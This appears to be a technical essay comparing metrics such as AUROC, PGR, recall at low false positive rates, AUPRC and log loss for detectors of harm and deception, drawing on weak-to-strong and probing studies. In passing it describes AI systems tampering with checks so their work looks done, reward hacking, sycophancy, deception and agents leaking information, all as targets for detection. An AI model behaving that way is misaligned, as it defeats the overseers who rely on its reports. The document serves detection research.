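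The team trained probes on prompts with Alice, tested them on prompts with Bob, and computed PGR from AUROC. Unlike in a weak-to-strong experiment, the ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor was a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the team trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

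Two datasets in this study show that PGR can become meaningless far below an AUROC of 1. On questions about who wrote a book, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64, and PGR ranged from 5.38 to −23.80 depending on the probe. On questions about capital cities (floor 0.89, ceiling 0.93), it ranged from −0.93 to −8.43. PGR is unreliable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small, wherever on the scale the gap lies. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROCs over datasets first and computed a single PGR from the averages. This weights each dataset in proportion to its gap, so the book dataset has almost no influence.

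For some of their probes, an AUROC of 0.5 is also too low a baseline for guessing. These probes learn without labels and can separate true from false statements without indicating which side is true. The team reversed such a probe if its AUROC on labelled data was below 0.5, which turns 0.3 into 0.7. After this step even probes with random weights can score well, so the team used those as the baseline.

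In a separate test, a detector trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly recognizing the name. They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, and tested the detector on names it hadn't seen. On all but one dataset, detection got worse or did not improve. Their best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. A high AUROC shows that a detector separates two groups of examples, but it may do so for the wrong reason, such as recognizing a name.

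*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem closer to deception, in which an AI system may make every check of its work come out positive without having done the work. In one of the paper's four datasets, a short program may or may not remove a diamond from a vault, and three checks report whether the diamond still seems to be there. The detector learns from easy cases, in which the checks are always right, and from harder cases with no correct labels. Its score is the probability that it ranks a case where the diamond is really there above one where all the checks are positive but the diamond is gone.

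Because AUROC does not depend on prevalence, this benchmark could use different proportions of faked cases for training and validation. In the diamond dataset, faked cases made up 10% of the hard training examples, because the team expected tampering to be uncommon, and 40% of the validation examples, which gives a more precise AUROC. With accuracy, this change would have altered the result as well as its precision.

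Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond dataset, and the two best reached AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.91 with a small code model. On a dataset about whether programs are correct, none did better than the simplest baseline. Some baselines scored well below 0.5 on a dataset of stories about AI systems with profit targets, so they tended to rank faked successes above real ones.

### The mix of easy and hard benign examples

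AUROC also depends on which benign examples are in the test set, even when prevalence stays fixed. Abbasi and colleagues changed these examples at fixed prevalence by varying the share of hard ones. A detector of bomb-making instructions, for example, would have a lower AUROC on a test set with more news reports about bombings, even if the share of harmful texts were the same.

We can add a group of hard benign texts to the running example. The weak supervisor's mean score for harmful texts is no higher than its mean score for these hard texts, while the student's is 0.25 higher and the ceiling's is 1 higher. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against easy and hard benign texts, weighted by each group's share of the benign texts.

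| Share of benign texts that are hard | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.760 | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.734 | 0.827 | 0.905 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.630 | 0.713 | 0.841 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.570 | 0.760 | 0.27 |

PGR falls by more than half because this student learned much less about the hard cases than about the easy ones. Prevalence and the models stay the same. A student with the opposite pattern would seem to recover more as the test got harder.

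Designers of real benchmarks also choose which kinds of cases to include. Roger and colleagues removed cases from their diamond validation set if the diamond was safe but at least one check would have been positive without the diamond. These cases are probably among the hardest to distinguish from successful tampering, so removing them may have raised the AUROCs.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models detect reward hacking in 5,021 examples from six sources. Across all the examples pooled together, Qwen 3.5 Flash had a slightly higher AUROC than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (0.962 against 0.960). But when AUROC was computed within each source and then averaged, Gemini scored higher (0.951 against 0.943). Pooling can reward a detector for ranking obvious reward hacking from one source above obviously clean work from another, which doesn't help it tell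 similar cases apart.

For the four strongest detectors that covered all six sources, AUROC was 7.7 to 12.2 points lower on two sources that contain long records of AI agents using tools. The sources differ in many other ways, including task and text length, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from difficulty alone.

Researchers can address this by reporting a separate AUROC for each kind of benign text. The overall AUROC is an average of these, weighted by each kind's share of the benign text, so readers can calculate it for any mix they expect. To calculate the PGR for that mix, they need the AUROCs of all three models, because PGRs can't be averaged with the same weights. This works well for the kinds of text the researchers included, but a deployed detector will also encounter others.

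### Thresholds that nobody would use

AUROC is recall averaged equally over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Few teams would run a detector that flags even 10% of benign texts, so most of that average comes from thresholds they wouldn't use. In the running example, false positive rates up to 5% contribute less than 2% of the student's AUROC.

Restricting the average to that range gives a different picture:

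| | AUROC | Average recall at false positive rates up to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.760 | 15.9% |
| Strong student | 0.856 | 30.1% |
| Strong ceiling | 0.921 | 48.0% |
| PGR | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The three models keep the same order here because their curves all have the same shape, but real curves can cross. For example, two students could have the same AUROC even if one ranks most examples well but gives its highest scores to a few harmless texts, while the other gives its highest scores to harmful texts but ranks the rest less well.

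Supporters of ranking scores can reply with a partial AUROC, which uses only the part of the curve below a chosen false positive rate. Like the full AUROC, it doesn't depend on prevalence under label shift. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reports both, with the partial AUROC covering false positive rates from 0% to 5%, though for detectors of machine-written text rather than harm.

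A partial AUROC requires choosing a limit on the false positive rate, and a sensible limit depends on prevalence. A 5% false positive rate may be tolerable if a tenth of texts are harmful, but not if one in several thousand is. The estimate is also less precise than the full AUROC because it depends heavily on the few benign examples with the highest scores. The full AUROC may still be better for comparing two training methods on a small test set. Partial AUROC, recall at a low false positive rate, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) are more informative for judging a detector.

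### Good rankings and bad decisions

A student can rank examples well but classify them poorly. Suppose the student in the running example gives every text a score 2 points higher than before, while its threshold stays at 0.75. Its AUROC is still 0.856, and its PGR on AUROC is still 0.59. But it now flags 89% of benign texts, so its balanced accuracy falls from 77.3% to 55.1%, and its PGR on balanced accuracy is −0.93.

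GPT-5 Nano had a milder form of this problem in the tests by Quan and colleagues. Its scores were generally too high, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 35.3% of clean examples, while Llama 4 Scout flagged 6.2%. The AUROCs (0.817 for GPT-5 Nano and 0.890 for Llama 4 Scout) show that GPT-5 Nano was the weaker detector, but they don't show that it would raise nearly six times as many false alarms.

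The usual reply is that choosing a threshold is a separate and easier problem. Mallen and colleagues report AUROC for their anomaly detectors to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold, and say that in practice the threshold should depend on how harmful false alarms and missed cases are. Some uses need no fixed threshold. If reviewers have time to read 100 texts a day, they can read the 100 with the highest scores, so only the ranking matters. Roger and colleagues think it plausible that discarding a fixed percentage of the most suspicious cases would be enough to avoid tampering in practice.

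Roger and colleagues also show that one can sometimes set a threshold without correct labels. They modelled the scores in the diamond dataset as a mixture of two normal curves, one for faked successes and one for real ones, and used these to find a threshold that should miss 5% of the fakes. With their two best detectors, the thresholds missed 3.8% and 3.5%. This is encouraging, but fakes made up at least a fifth of the cases where all checks were positive. If fakes had made up 1%, their curve would have been much harder to find. Roger and colleagues also warn that real data may form more than two clusters.

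Moving a threshold from one kind of data to another can be harder still. Mallen and colleagues point out that a detector trained on easy, truthful examples may classify hard, truthful ones as unusual too, so a threshold that suits the easy examples could flag too many of the hard ones. Averaging AUROC within each source would not reveal this problem, because it never compares scores from different sources. GPT-5 Nano's average AUROC within sources was 0.857, higher than its pooled AUROC of 0.817. The two figures weight the sources differently, but another possible reason for the gap is that the model's scores were generally higher on some sources than on others. If so, no single threshold would suit all the sources.

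Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, used the same two models as EleutherAI for most of their experiments. They used AUROC on validation data to decide when to stop training, but reported accuracy on balanced test sets. This seems sensible, since accuracy reflects the student's decisions as well as its ranking. If harmful examples were rare in the test set, however, they would have to choose the threshold much more carefully.

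## The case for scoring at the deployment base rate

A harm detector is only useful if people can cope with its false alarms, each of which takes up a reviewer's time or blocks a harmless request. Supporters of deployment-based scores therefore measure how much harm a detector catches at a false positive rate its users can tolerate, and compute PGR from that.

The false positive rate that users can tolerate depends heavily on how many benign examples the detector has to process. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tests a detector of malicious Python packages with two groups of users. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, a false positive rate of 0.1% meant 2.18 false alarms and 2.48 correct detections a day. A software company that depended on only 584 packages could accept a threshold that had given a 10% false positive rate on earlier data, because it led to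 1.24 false alarms a day.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Researchers choose a false positive rate, often 1%, set each model's threshold so that it flags that share of the benign test examples, and measure recall. When the rate is 1%, they usually call the result TPR@1%FPR, where TPR (true positive rate) is another name for recall. Like AUROC, this metric doesn't depend on prevalence under label shift.

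In the running example, all three models have the same distribution of benign scores, so a threshold of 2.33 gives each of them a false positive rate of 1%. Recall is then Φ(d − 2.33). Other rates work the same way:

| False positive rate | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.9% | 58.6% | 76.4% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 20.4% | 37.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 5.6% | 13.8% | 0.31 |

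PGR was 0.59 when computed from AUROC. PGR falls as the allowed false positive rate decreases, because the ceiling's advantage over the student is proportionally larger at high thresholds.

The thresholds that suit balanced data give higher recall, but at 1% prevalence their precision is only 2.2% for the weak supervisor, 3.3% for the student and 5.1% for the ceiling. Thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate raise precision to 8.5%, 17.1% and 27.3%. Most flags are still false alarms, but reviewers might be able to work with those from the ceiling.

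### Two students with the same AUROC

The student described so far, the narrow student, has scores for harmful examples with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A hypothetical wide student has scores for harmful examples with a mean of about 2.37 and a standard deviation of 2. It gives very high scores to blatant harm and low scores to some subtle harm. Both students give benign examples the same scores.

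For normal scores with different spreads, AUROC is Φ(m / √(1 + s²)), where m is the mean of the harmful scores and s is their standard deviation. Both students have an AUROC of 0.856, so both have a PGR of 0.59 on that metric. At a 1% false positive rate, however, they are very different:

| | AUROC | PGR on AUROC | Recall at 1% false positive rate | PGR on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow student | 0.856 | 0.59 | 20% | 0.40 |
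| Wide student | 0.856 | 0.59 | 51% | about 1.5 |

The wide student even beats the ceiling, which catches 37%. A researcher who reported only AUROC would conclude that the two training methods worked equally well, although one detector catches two and a half times as much harm with the same number of false alarms.

The wide student is better at false positive rates below about 26%, and the narrow student is better above that. If users had to catch 95% of harmful texts, the narrow student would flag 56% of benign texts and the wide one 82%. The wide student is therefore the better choice for reviewers with limited time, but the narrow one is better for a team that must avoid missing subtle harm.

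### The precision-recall curve and its area

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The area under the curve, AUPRC, is the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.27 is poor on balanced data but fairly good when 1% of examples are harmful.

AUPRC changes with prevalence even when the models stay the same, and so does a PGR based on it. These are the values for the running example:

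| Prevalence | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.753 | 0.854 | 0.922 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.042 | 0.115 | 0.269 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.062 | 0.20 |

The older case for precision-recall curves is that the ROC curve hides false alarms when harm is rare. An increase in the false positive rate from 1% to 2% is barely visible on an ROC curve, but it doubles the number of false alarms and, at 1% prevalence and 20% recall, cuts precision from about 17% to 9%. Many researchers have concluded that AUPRC is a better metric than AUROC for rare classes.

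McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that conclusion. They show that the two areas have nearly the same form:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

Here π is prevalence, FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and flagged(t) is the share of all examples that score above t. Both averages use the scores of the harmful examples as thresholds. Few examples score above a high threshold, so dividing by flagged(t) gives more weight to false alarms with high scores.

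Their second theorem concerns mistakes in which a harmful example ranks immediately below a benign one. Swapping the two examples raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the mistake is, but it raises AUPRC more if the mistake is near the top of the ranking. Suppose a detector ranks ten texts and puts the two harmful ones second and sixth. Moving either up one place raises AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75. AUPRC, estimated as the average precision at the two harmful texts, starts at 0.42. It rises to 0.67 if the second-place text moves up, but only to 0.45 if the sixth-place text does.

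The choice between AUROC and AUPRC therefore depends on which mistakes matter most, which rarity alone doesn't determine. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for uses such as cancer screening, where missing a case is very harmful and thresholds are likely to be low. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, as when a company picks a few molecules for expensive tests, if fairness between groups is not a concern.

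AUPRC can be unfair because it can favor groups in which positive examples are more common. The paper's third theorem covers a model that is perfectly calibrated on one of two groups. As positives in that group become extremely rare, the correction that most raises AUPRC is almost certain to lie entirely within the other group. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly within the 5% group, and in one version it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. The effect was milder on four real datasets, with mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences.

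The same could happen with different kinds of harm. If insults are common and requests for help with weapons are rare, a team that picks its student by AUPRC might choose one that has improved at detecting insults but become worse at detecting weapons requests. A single recall figure for all harm might not show this either, so reporting recall for each kind would help.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The source these papers cited most often argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve for rare classes, but not that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better metric. Readers can use the curve to look up the precision at the recall they need, whereas the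 area averages precision over all recall levels.

Defenders of AUPRC also complain that AUROC looks misleadingly high when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues reply that how high a score is doesn't matter when comparing models, as long as the right improvements raise it. This reply is convincing for comparing two student models, but less so for deciding whether to deploy one.

Harm detection doesn't fully fit their recommendations. Missing a request for help with a biological weapon could lead to extreme harm, which favors a low threshold and AUROC. But a team with only a few reviewers can't use a low threshold, however harmful a miss would be, so mistakes among the highest scores matter most. In that situation, recall at a fixed false positive rate seems a better basis for PGR than AUPRC, because it measures performance at the relevant threshold and doesn't change with prevalence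 under label shift.

### Putting a cost on each error

Another approach is to choose the threshold by cost. If a miss costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_alarm, the expected cost per example is

cost = π × C_miss × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × C_alarm × false positive rate

In the running example, the cheapest threshold is

t = d/2 + ln[(1 − π) × C_alarm / (π × C_miss)] / d

Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are harmful and a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. Flagging nothing would then be as bad as 2,000 false alarms. At the threshold that minimizes each model's weighted error total, the total is equivalent to 1,906 false alarms for the weak supervisor, 1,591 for the student and 1,197 for the ceiling. Applying the PGR formula to these totals gives 0.44. The formula still works when lower is better because the signs cancel.

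The result depends on the cost ratio:

| A miss is as bad as | PGR on cost at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 0.07 |
| 5 false alarms | 0.24 |
| 20 false alarms | 0.44 |
| 99 false alarms | 0.55 |

The first row matches the PGR on plain accuracy and the last row matches the PGR on balanced accuracy, because each metric implies the cost ratio used in that row.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) develop probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed. They choose thresholds that minimize a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The team almost never wants to flag an ordinary request, but can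 accept occasionally flagging one of those security questions.

These weights strongly affect which probe looks best. A simple linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts but rarely flagged ordinary requests, and its weighted test error was 6.2%. Another probe caught all of those attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, so its error was 21.9%. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 3% of the long attacks, flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, and had an error of 2.6%.

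Because the weights apply to error rates rather than counts, how bad they make a miss relative to a false alarm depends on the prevalence of attacks. With one set of ordinary requests and one set of attacks, the weights might be 50 for the false-alarm rate and 5 for the miss rate. A miss would then be as bad as about 10 false alarms if 1% of requests are attacks, and about 1,000 if only 0.01% are.

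### Detectors scored both ways

Several recent studies report both AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes for harmful requests on 12 small language models, using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts for each probe. The test prompts included three sources not used for fitting. Three fitting methods had nearly equal average AUROCs of 0.982, 0.975 and 0.962, but their average recalls were 79.7%, 70.6% and 60.7%. ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.94 but a recall of only 30%.

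The difference was even larger when Llorente-Saguer applied a probe from the base version of Gemma 3 to the version trained to follow instructions. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a probe fitted directly to that version, while its recall was 18%, compared with 75%. He recommends that safety papers report performance at low false positive rates by default.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tests ways to detect conversations in which an AI system's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. Some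 detectors also ranked differently depending on the metric. The probes had a higher AUROC than Llama 3.1 8B prompted to classify the conversations, but Llama had higher recall at the 1% false positive rate.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found similar reversals. They tested five probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using data that differed from the training data. For high-stakes conversations, the probe with the highest AUROC did not have the highest recall. For sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim, two probes had AUROCs of 0.879 and 0.861, but the first detected four times as many cases as the second. Recall was even lower for deception in role-play scenarios, where the best probe detected only 7.8% of cases.

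Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims caught 19%, 57% and 100% of deceptive runs at the 1%, 2% and 5% settings. A combined detector that also covers concealment and evasive wording caught 18%, 36% and 74%. Its AUROC was clearly lower, but it did about as well as the false-claims probe at the strictest setting, 1%.

| Detector | Study | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
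| Harmful requests, best fitting method | Llorente-Saguer | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| False claims by agents | Zhang and colleagues | 0.979 | 18.9% |
| Any deception by agents | Zhang and colleagues | 0.943 | 17.9% |
| ShieldGemma, harmful requests | Llorente-Saguer | 0.94 | 30% |
| Sycophancy, difference of averages at the last token | Bajwa and Poesio | 0.879 | 20.0% |
| Sycophancy, attention probe | Bajwa and Poesio | 0.861 | 5.0% |
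| High stakes, logistic regression averaged over tokens | Bajwa and Poesio | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| High stakes, attention probe | Bajwa and Poesio | 0.755 | 7.3% |

The table shows that AUROC is a poor guide to recall at a strict threshold. An AUROC of about 0.98 came with a recall of 80% in one study and 19% in another. The table can't show which study has the best detector, because the studies use different data and Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn.

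Some detectors catch almost nothing when the false positive rate has to be low. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested ways to detect AI agent sessions that used tampered tools. Qwen, a language model that gave each session a confidence score, caught 73.2% of the malicious sessions at a 7.3% false positive rate. When that rate was capped at 5% or 1%, it caught only 0.7%, because many sessions had the same score and a threshold has to flag all of them or none. A weak supervisor that gives only yes/no answers has an extreme form of this problem, since it has only one useful threshold.

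The false positive rate also depends on whether calls or whole runs are counted. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that flags calls in which an AI agent leaks information. Its threshold was set to flag about 5% of calls in control runs. On test runs, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. In the 51 runs where the agent refused to leak anything, it flagged 77 of 1,407 calls, or 5.5%, but 30 of those runs had at least one false alarm. For someone who investigates whole runs, the false positive rate was therefore 59%.

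*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) instead uses AUROC as its main metric for deception probes, because its aim is to study how language models represent lies, not to build a detector for deployment. It acknowledges that real lie detectors need strict limits on false positives, but leaves testing under such limits to future work. AUROC is a reasonable choice for that aim, and may also be reasonable for weak-to-strong experiments that measure only what a model has learned.

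### When harm is rare within a single input

Recall stays the same at different prevalences only if the detector scores each example the same way whatever the mix. This can fail when a model reads many texts at once. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested this by asking three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to list the harmful sentences in inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens, where harmful and harmless sentences were mixed at random. They varied the harmful share from 5% to 50% and ran each setting 128 times.

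Precision and recall both improved as the harmful share rose. Precision would improve even if the models judged each sentence as before, but recall would not. In another test, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Recall fell, so the models missed harmful sentences they would have found in a shorter input. In these tests, prevalence also affected how well the models detected harm.

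The models were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at finding them. When Llama 3 judged comments for toxicity one at a time, it flagged 37% of them, although only about 11% were toxic. In long inputs, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share, but it missed more of the harmful sentences. A team that checked only the number of flags could easily overlook these misses.

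The single-sentence experiments also show how much a balanced test can understate differences between detectors. Balancing the toxic comments raised precision from 28% to 76% for Llama 3 and from 47% to 88% for Qwen 2.5. If recall and false positive rates stayed the same at 1% prevalence, precision would be about 3% for Llama and 7% for Qwen, so Llama would raise more than twice as many false alarms for each toxic comment it found. The models gave only yes/no answers, so the study can't show whether a different threshold would have reduced the gap.

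### Few examples and a guessed base rate

One weakness of these scores is that they depend on a small part of the test set. With 1,000 benign examples, the ten that score highest set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Bajwa and Poesio don't report recall at that rate for test sets with fewer than 100 negative examples, because a single false alarm would put the rate above 1%. One of their deception datasets has only 27 honest examples. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on it, but 27 examples are too few to measure the probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate.

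Supporters can reply that benign examples are easy to collect because almost all ordinary traffic is benign. A team could score 100,000 texts and have people check only the few thousand with the highest scores, which would be enough to find the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. This makes the threshold more precise, but sampling error in recall remains a problem because it is still difficult to find enough harmful examples.

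Researchers can also score at more than one false positive rate. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the area under the ROC curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. In that paper, the metric closely followed recall at a 1% false positive rate. It is less sensitive to an arbitrary choice of threshold, but it still needs many benign examples.

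The base rate is also often a guess, and an error as large as the one in the forecast by Williams and colleagues would matter a great deal. At a 1% false positive rate, the ceiling in the running example has 27% precision if 1% of texts are harmful, but less than 2% if harm is 20 times rarer.

The acceptable false positive rate is also uncertain, and it depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. McKenzie and colleagues argue that their probes could run at false positive rates of 20% to 40% if a more expensive model checked the flagged conversations before anyone acted on them. In the running example, the wide student is clearly better at a 1% rate, but the narrow student is better at 40%. Two teams that agree on all the measurements could therefore reasonably prefer different students.

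When the deployment base rate is uncertain, researchers can report results for a range of plausible rates. If one student is better across the whole range, they can choose it without knowing the exact rate. They still can't give a single recovery figure, because in the running example PGR on AUPRC falls from 0.60 to 0.20 as prevalence drops from 50% to 0.1%.

Researchers who calculate such a range also usually assume that the scores within each class stay the same as prevalence changes. Recall fell in the long inputs when harmful sentences became rarer, so using the original recall to recalculate precision would have overstated precision. Researchers have to run the detector on data with the lower prevalence to find such a drop.

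## The case for calibrated probabilities

Recall at a fixed false positive rate and cost-based scores both require researchers to guess what the detector's users will want. If the student states honest probabilities, users can decide for themselves. They should flag a text when its probability of harm is above

C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

where C_alarm is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. A team that thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms would flag everything above 1/21, or 4.8%. A team with a ratio of 5 would flag everything above 1/6, or 16.7%. Both can use the same detector without measuring anything again. Supporters of this view therefore compute PGR from a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

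### Log loss and the Brier score

Suppose a detector gives a text a probability p of being harmful. Its log loss on that text is −ln p if the text is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is benign. Its Brier score is (1 − p)² if the text is harmful and p² if it is benign. Researchers average either score over all examples, and lower is better.

A harmful text given an 80% probability of being harmful adds a log loss of 0.22 and a Brier score of 0.04. If it is given 1%, it adds 4.61 and 0.98. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but log loss has no upper limit. A supervisor that gives only yes/no labels, read as 100% and 0%, has an infinite log loss after a single mistake, so only the Brier score is usable for it.

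Both scores are proper losses. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, define these as losses whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true ones. Suppose 20% of some kind of text is harmful, and a detector gives every text of that kind the same p. Its expected Brier score is

0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p² = (p − 0.2)² + 0.16

which is lowest at p = 0.2. Its expected log loss is lowest where 0.2/p = 0.8/(1 − p), which is also at 0.2. Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. The expected absolute error would be 0.2 + 0.6p, so the detector would do best by calling all of these texts certainly safe.

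Each score also splits into two parts. Take all the examples that get the same probability p, and write q for the share of them that are harmful. Then

Brier score = average of (p − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

log loss = average of KL(q‖p) + average of H(q)

Here KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q. H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy, which is largest at q = 0.5. In both formulas, the term that compares p with q measures calibration, and the other term measures how well the scores separate harmful from benign texts. This second quantity is close to what AUROC measures, and rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect it, but unlike AUROC it depends on prevalence.

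The detector in the first section gave a 90% probability of harm to all 575 texts it flagged, though only 80 were harmful. Suppose it gives the other 9,425 texts a probability of 0.2%, which is their true rate of harm.

| | Calibration part | Separation part | Total | Answering 1% for every text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.0916 | 0.0375 | 0.1291 | 0.0560 |
| Brier score | 0.0333 | 0.0089 | 0.0422 | 0.0099 |

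On both scores the detector does worse than a constant answer of 1%, entirely because of its 90% figure. Replacing that figure with the true 13.9% would remove the calibration part, and the detector would then beat the constant answer.

### Recovery when lower is better

As with costs, the PGR formula works for losses, but it is easier to read with both differences reversed:

PGR = (weak loss − student loss) / (weak loss − ceiling loss)

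The three models in the running example give scores, which Bayes' rule can turn into probabilities. With two normal curves and balanced classes, the log odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal d × score − d²/2. On balanced data, the log loss is 0.582 for the weak supervisor, 0.472 for the student and 0.356 for the ceiling, which gives a PGR of 0.49. Using the Brier score instead gives a PGR of 0.51.

Log loss also reveals a failure that AUROC does not. The student whose scores were all 2 points too high kept its PGR of 0.59 on AUROC. If it uses the same rule for its probabilities, its log loss on balanced data is 1.10, which gives a PGR of −2.3. The separation part of that loss is still 0.472. Subtracting a constant from every log odds would restore the student's PGR to 0.49, so a team that looks at both parts can see that the student learned the distinction and only needs recalibrating.

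### Correcting for a new base rate

Probabilities that are right on balanced data are far too high when harm is rare. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm given the text = π/(1 − π) × how much likelier the text is among harmful texts than among benign ones

Under label shift, only π/(1 − π) changes. Taking logarithms gives the correction:

new log odds = old log odds + ln(π_new/(1 − π_new)) − ln(π_old/(1 − π_old))

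Suppose a detector trained on balanced data gives a text a 0.90 probability of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. At 1% prevalence, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the new odds are 9 to 99 and the probability is 1/12, or 0.083. The team that considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms would still flag this text, but the team that considers a miss as bad as 5 false alarms would not.

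| | Balanced data | 1% harmful, uncorrected | 1% harmful, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.0511 |
| Strong student | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.0451 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.0374 |
| Always answering with the prevalence | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.0560 |
| PGR (from unrounded losses) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Without the correction, even the ceiling's log loss at 1% prevalence is more than six times that of a detector that answers 1% for every text. This doesn't show up in PGR, which stays at 0.49 because in this example each model's average loss is the same on harmful texts as on benign ones. A "student" that answered 1% for every text would have a PGR of 2.3, despite having learned nothing about harm. After the correction, its PGR is −0.36 and the real student's is 0.43. The real student's drop from 0.49 is much smaller than the drop in PGR measured with plain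 accuracy.

The correction requires that the original probabilities were calibrated, that the texts within each class are distributed as before, and that someone knows the new prevalence. If the true prevalence were 0.05% instead of the assumed 1%, the text in the example would have a probability of about 0.4% instead of 8.3%. But users can easily fix a wrong guess later by adding another constant to the log odds.

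### Whether students inherit miscalibration

A student learns its probabilities from its supervisor, so it may also learn the supervisor's overconfidence. If the weak supervisor in the running example learned from balanced data and then labeled a pool with 1% harmful texts, its uncorrected probabilities would average 40%.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study this with theory and experiments. They measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For two classes, their bound on the student's calibration amounts to

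|student ECE − weak ECE| ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

where D is the average divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's. A student that imitates its supervisor closely should therefore end up about as well or as badly calibrated. The bound is loose, since a D of only 0.01 still allows a difference of 10 percentage points.

The bound can also fail as stated. Suppose that on balanced data the supervisor gives every text a 50% probability of being harmful, so its ECE is zero, while the student gives every harmful text 51% and every benign one 49%. Because the two models nearly agree, the bound limits the student's ECE to about 1.4 points. But the student's ECE is 49 points, because all of the texts it scores at 51% are harmful and none of those it scores at 49% are. It has a perfect AUROC, but its probabilities are almost useless. The theorem is better treated as a rule of thumb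 about imitation than as a guarantee.

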